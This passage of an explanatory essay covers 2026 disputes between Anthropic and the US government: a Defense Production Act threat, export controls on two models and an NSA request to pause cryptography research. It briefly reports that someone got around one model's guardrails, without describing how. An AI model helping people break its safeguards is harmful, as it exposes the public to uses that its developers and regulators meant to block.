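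Amodei had already softened his tone once, perhaps because of the government's pressure. In early March he apologised for the leaked memo in which he accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. He said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Anthropic still sued the government on the next working day and kept both of its red lines, so the Times of India's description of the apology as a complete U-turn seems exaggerated.

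### The threat to compel supply

A government that depends on a lab's product can try to take it by law, as Hegseth threatened to do in February under the Defense Production Act. Three days later the president threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help while agencies phased Claude out.

A lab that loses a contract can find other customers, but an order under the Act would take away its right to decline the sale. The threat of such an order also hardly depends on how much the lab earns from the government. Hegseth could have made the same threat if Anthropic had earned nothing from the Pentagon, as long as the military wanted Claude badly enough.

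An order could have removed Anthropic's usage policy easily, because the policy is only a term in a contract and the Pentagon already had a working copy of the model. It would have been much harder to compel Anthropic to train a new model that refused less. Its researchers would have had to do the work, some might have resigned, and officials would have struggled to tell whether the rest were trying. It is also doubtful whether a law about supplying goods could require a company to redesign them.

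Anthropic did not give in. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier also weakened the case for compelling the company, since a government has less need to seize a product it can replace without disruption. The government did not carry out the threat, and within months it had agreements with several other labs. It needed Claude most in February, when it had the fewest alternatives. If a lab again became the only supplier of something the military urgently wanted, it could expect a similar threat.

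### The export controls of June 2026

In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worried people could get around Fable 5's guardrails, a concern Anthropic had dismissed, according to Semafor. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, Business Standard reported. It presumably could not tell foreign users from American ones reliably enough, since a single business account may have users in many countries.

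This affected customers much more broadly than the supply chain designation. Most could legally ignore the designation, but none could use a model that Anthropic had switched off. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time, and Semafor remarked that it is hard to take a company worth nearly $1 trillion public when one of its main products is off the market.

Anthropic complied with the controls and, Fortune (2026) reported, sent senior technical staff to Washington over the following weekend to oppose them. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic made the models available again. In its filing, the company warned investors that something similar could happen in future.

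The government had a better safety argument here than in its dispute over Claude's military uses. In February it had wanted Anthropic to remove limits, but in June it thought the company's safeguards were too weak. Semafor published a column arguing that Anthropic had praised its own testing so highly that officials were surprised when someone broke through the model's guardrails, and that the company could have compromised. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told DW that many of Anthropic's problems with the government came from taking on "the functions of a government". Deciding whether a dangerous technology may leave the country is one of those functions. A completely independent lab could refuse unsafe uses of its models, but it could also release an unsafe model.

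Anthropic still had reason to be suspicious of the timing. Hegseth celebrated that weekend, posting that "every passing day" proved he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. But the Commerce Department had given a specific reason for acting, and Hegseth's celebration does not show that the reason was false. Anthropic's warning about selective enforcement would be much more convincing if a rival's guardrails failed in the same way and the government did not restrict that model.

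### The request to pause cryptography research

The most recent pressure concerned what labs may study. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and intercepts foreign ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. It also asked them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

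Both labs found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and they told the government first. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, describes their response. The labs named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

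The labs therefore did much of what a cautious government would want without publicly accepting the agency's main request. The NSA had a serious reason for that request, because a criminal who learned of such a weakness could use it before anyone had replaced the affected systems. But the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The NSA also has mixed interests, since it wants to protect American systems but could use a weakness that nobody else knows about to help it read foreign messages. If only a team working with the NSA could study these weaknesses, the public would have to trust the agency to have them fixed.

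OpenAI and Anthropic took the same position, although OpenAI was a Pentagon supplier in good standing and Anthropic was still fighting its designation in court. This is only weak evidence that a lab's sales to the government did not determine its answer, because the two companies wrote their statement together. Acting jointly may also have made it easier to resist, since neither had to fear that the other would win favour by agreeing first. The statement does not rule out that either company privately agreed to part of the request. An informal request leaves no order for a court to review, so if a lab quietly stopped a line of research to please the government, outsiders might never find out.
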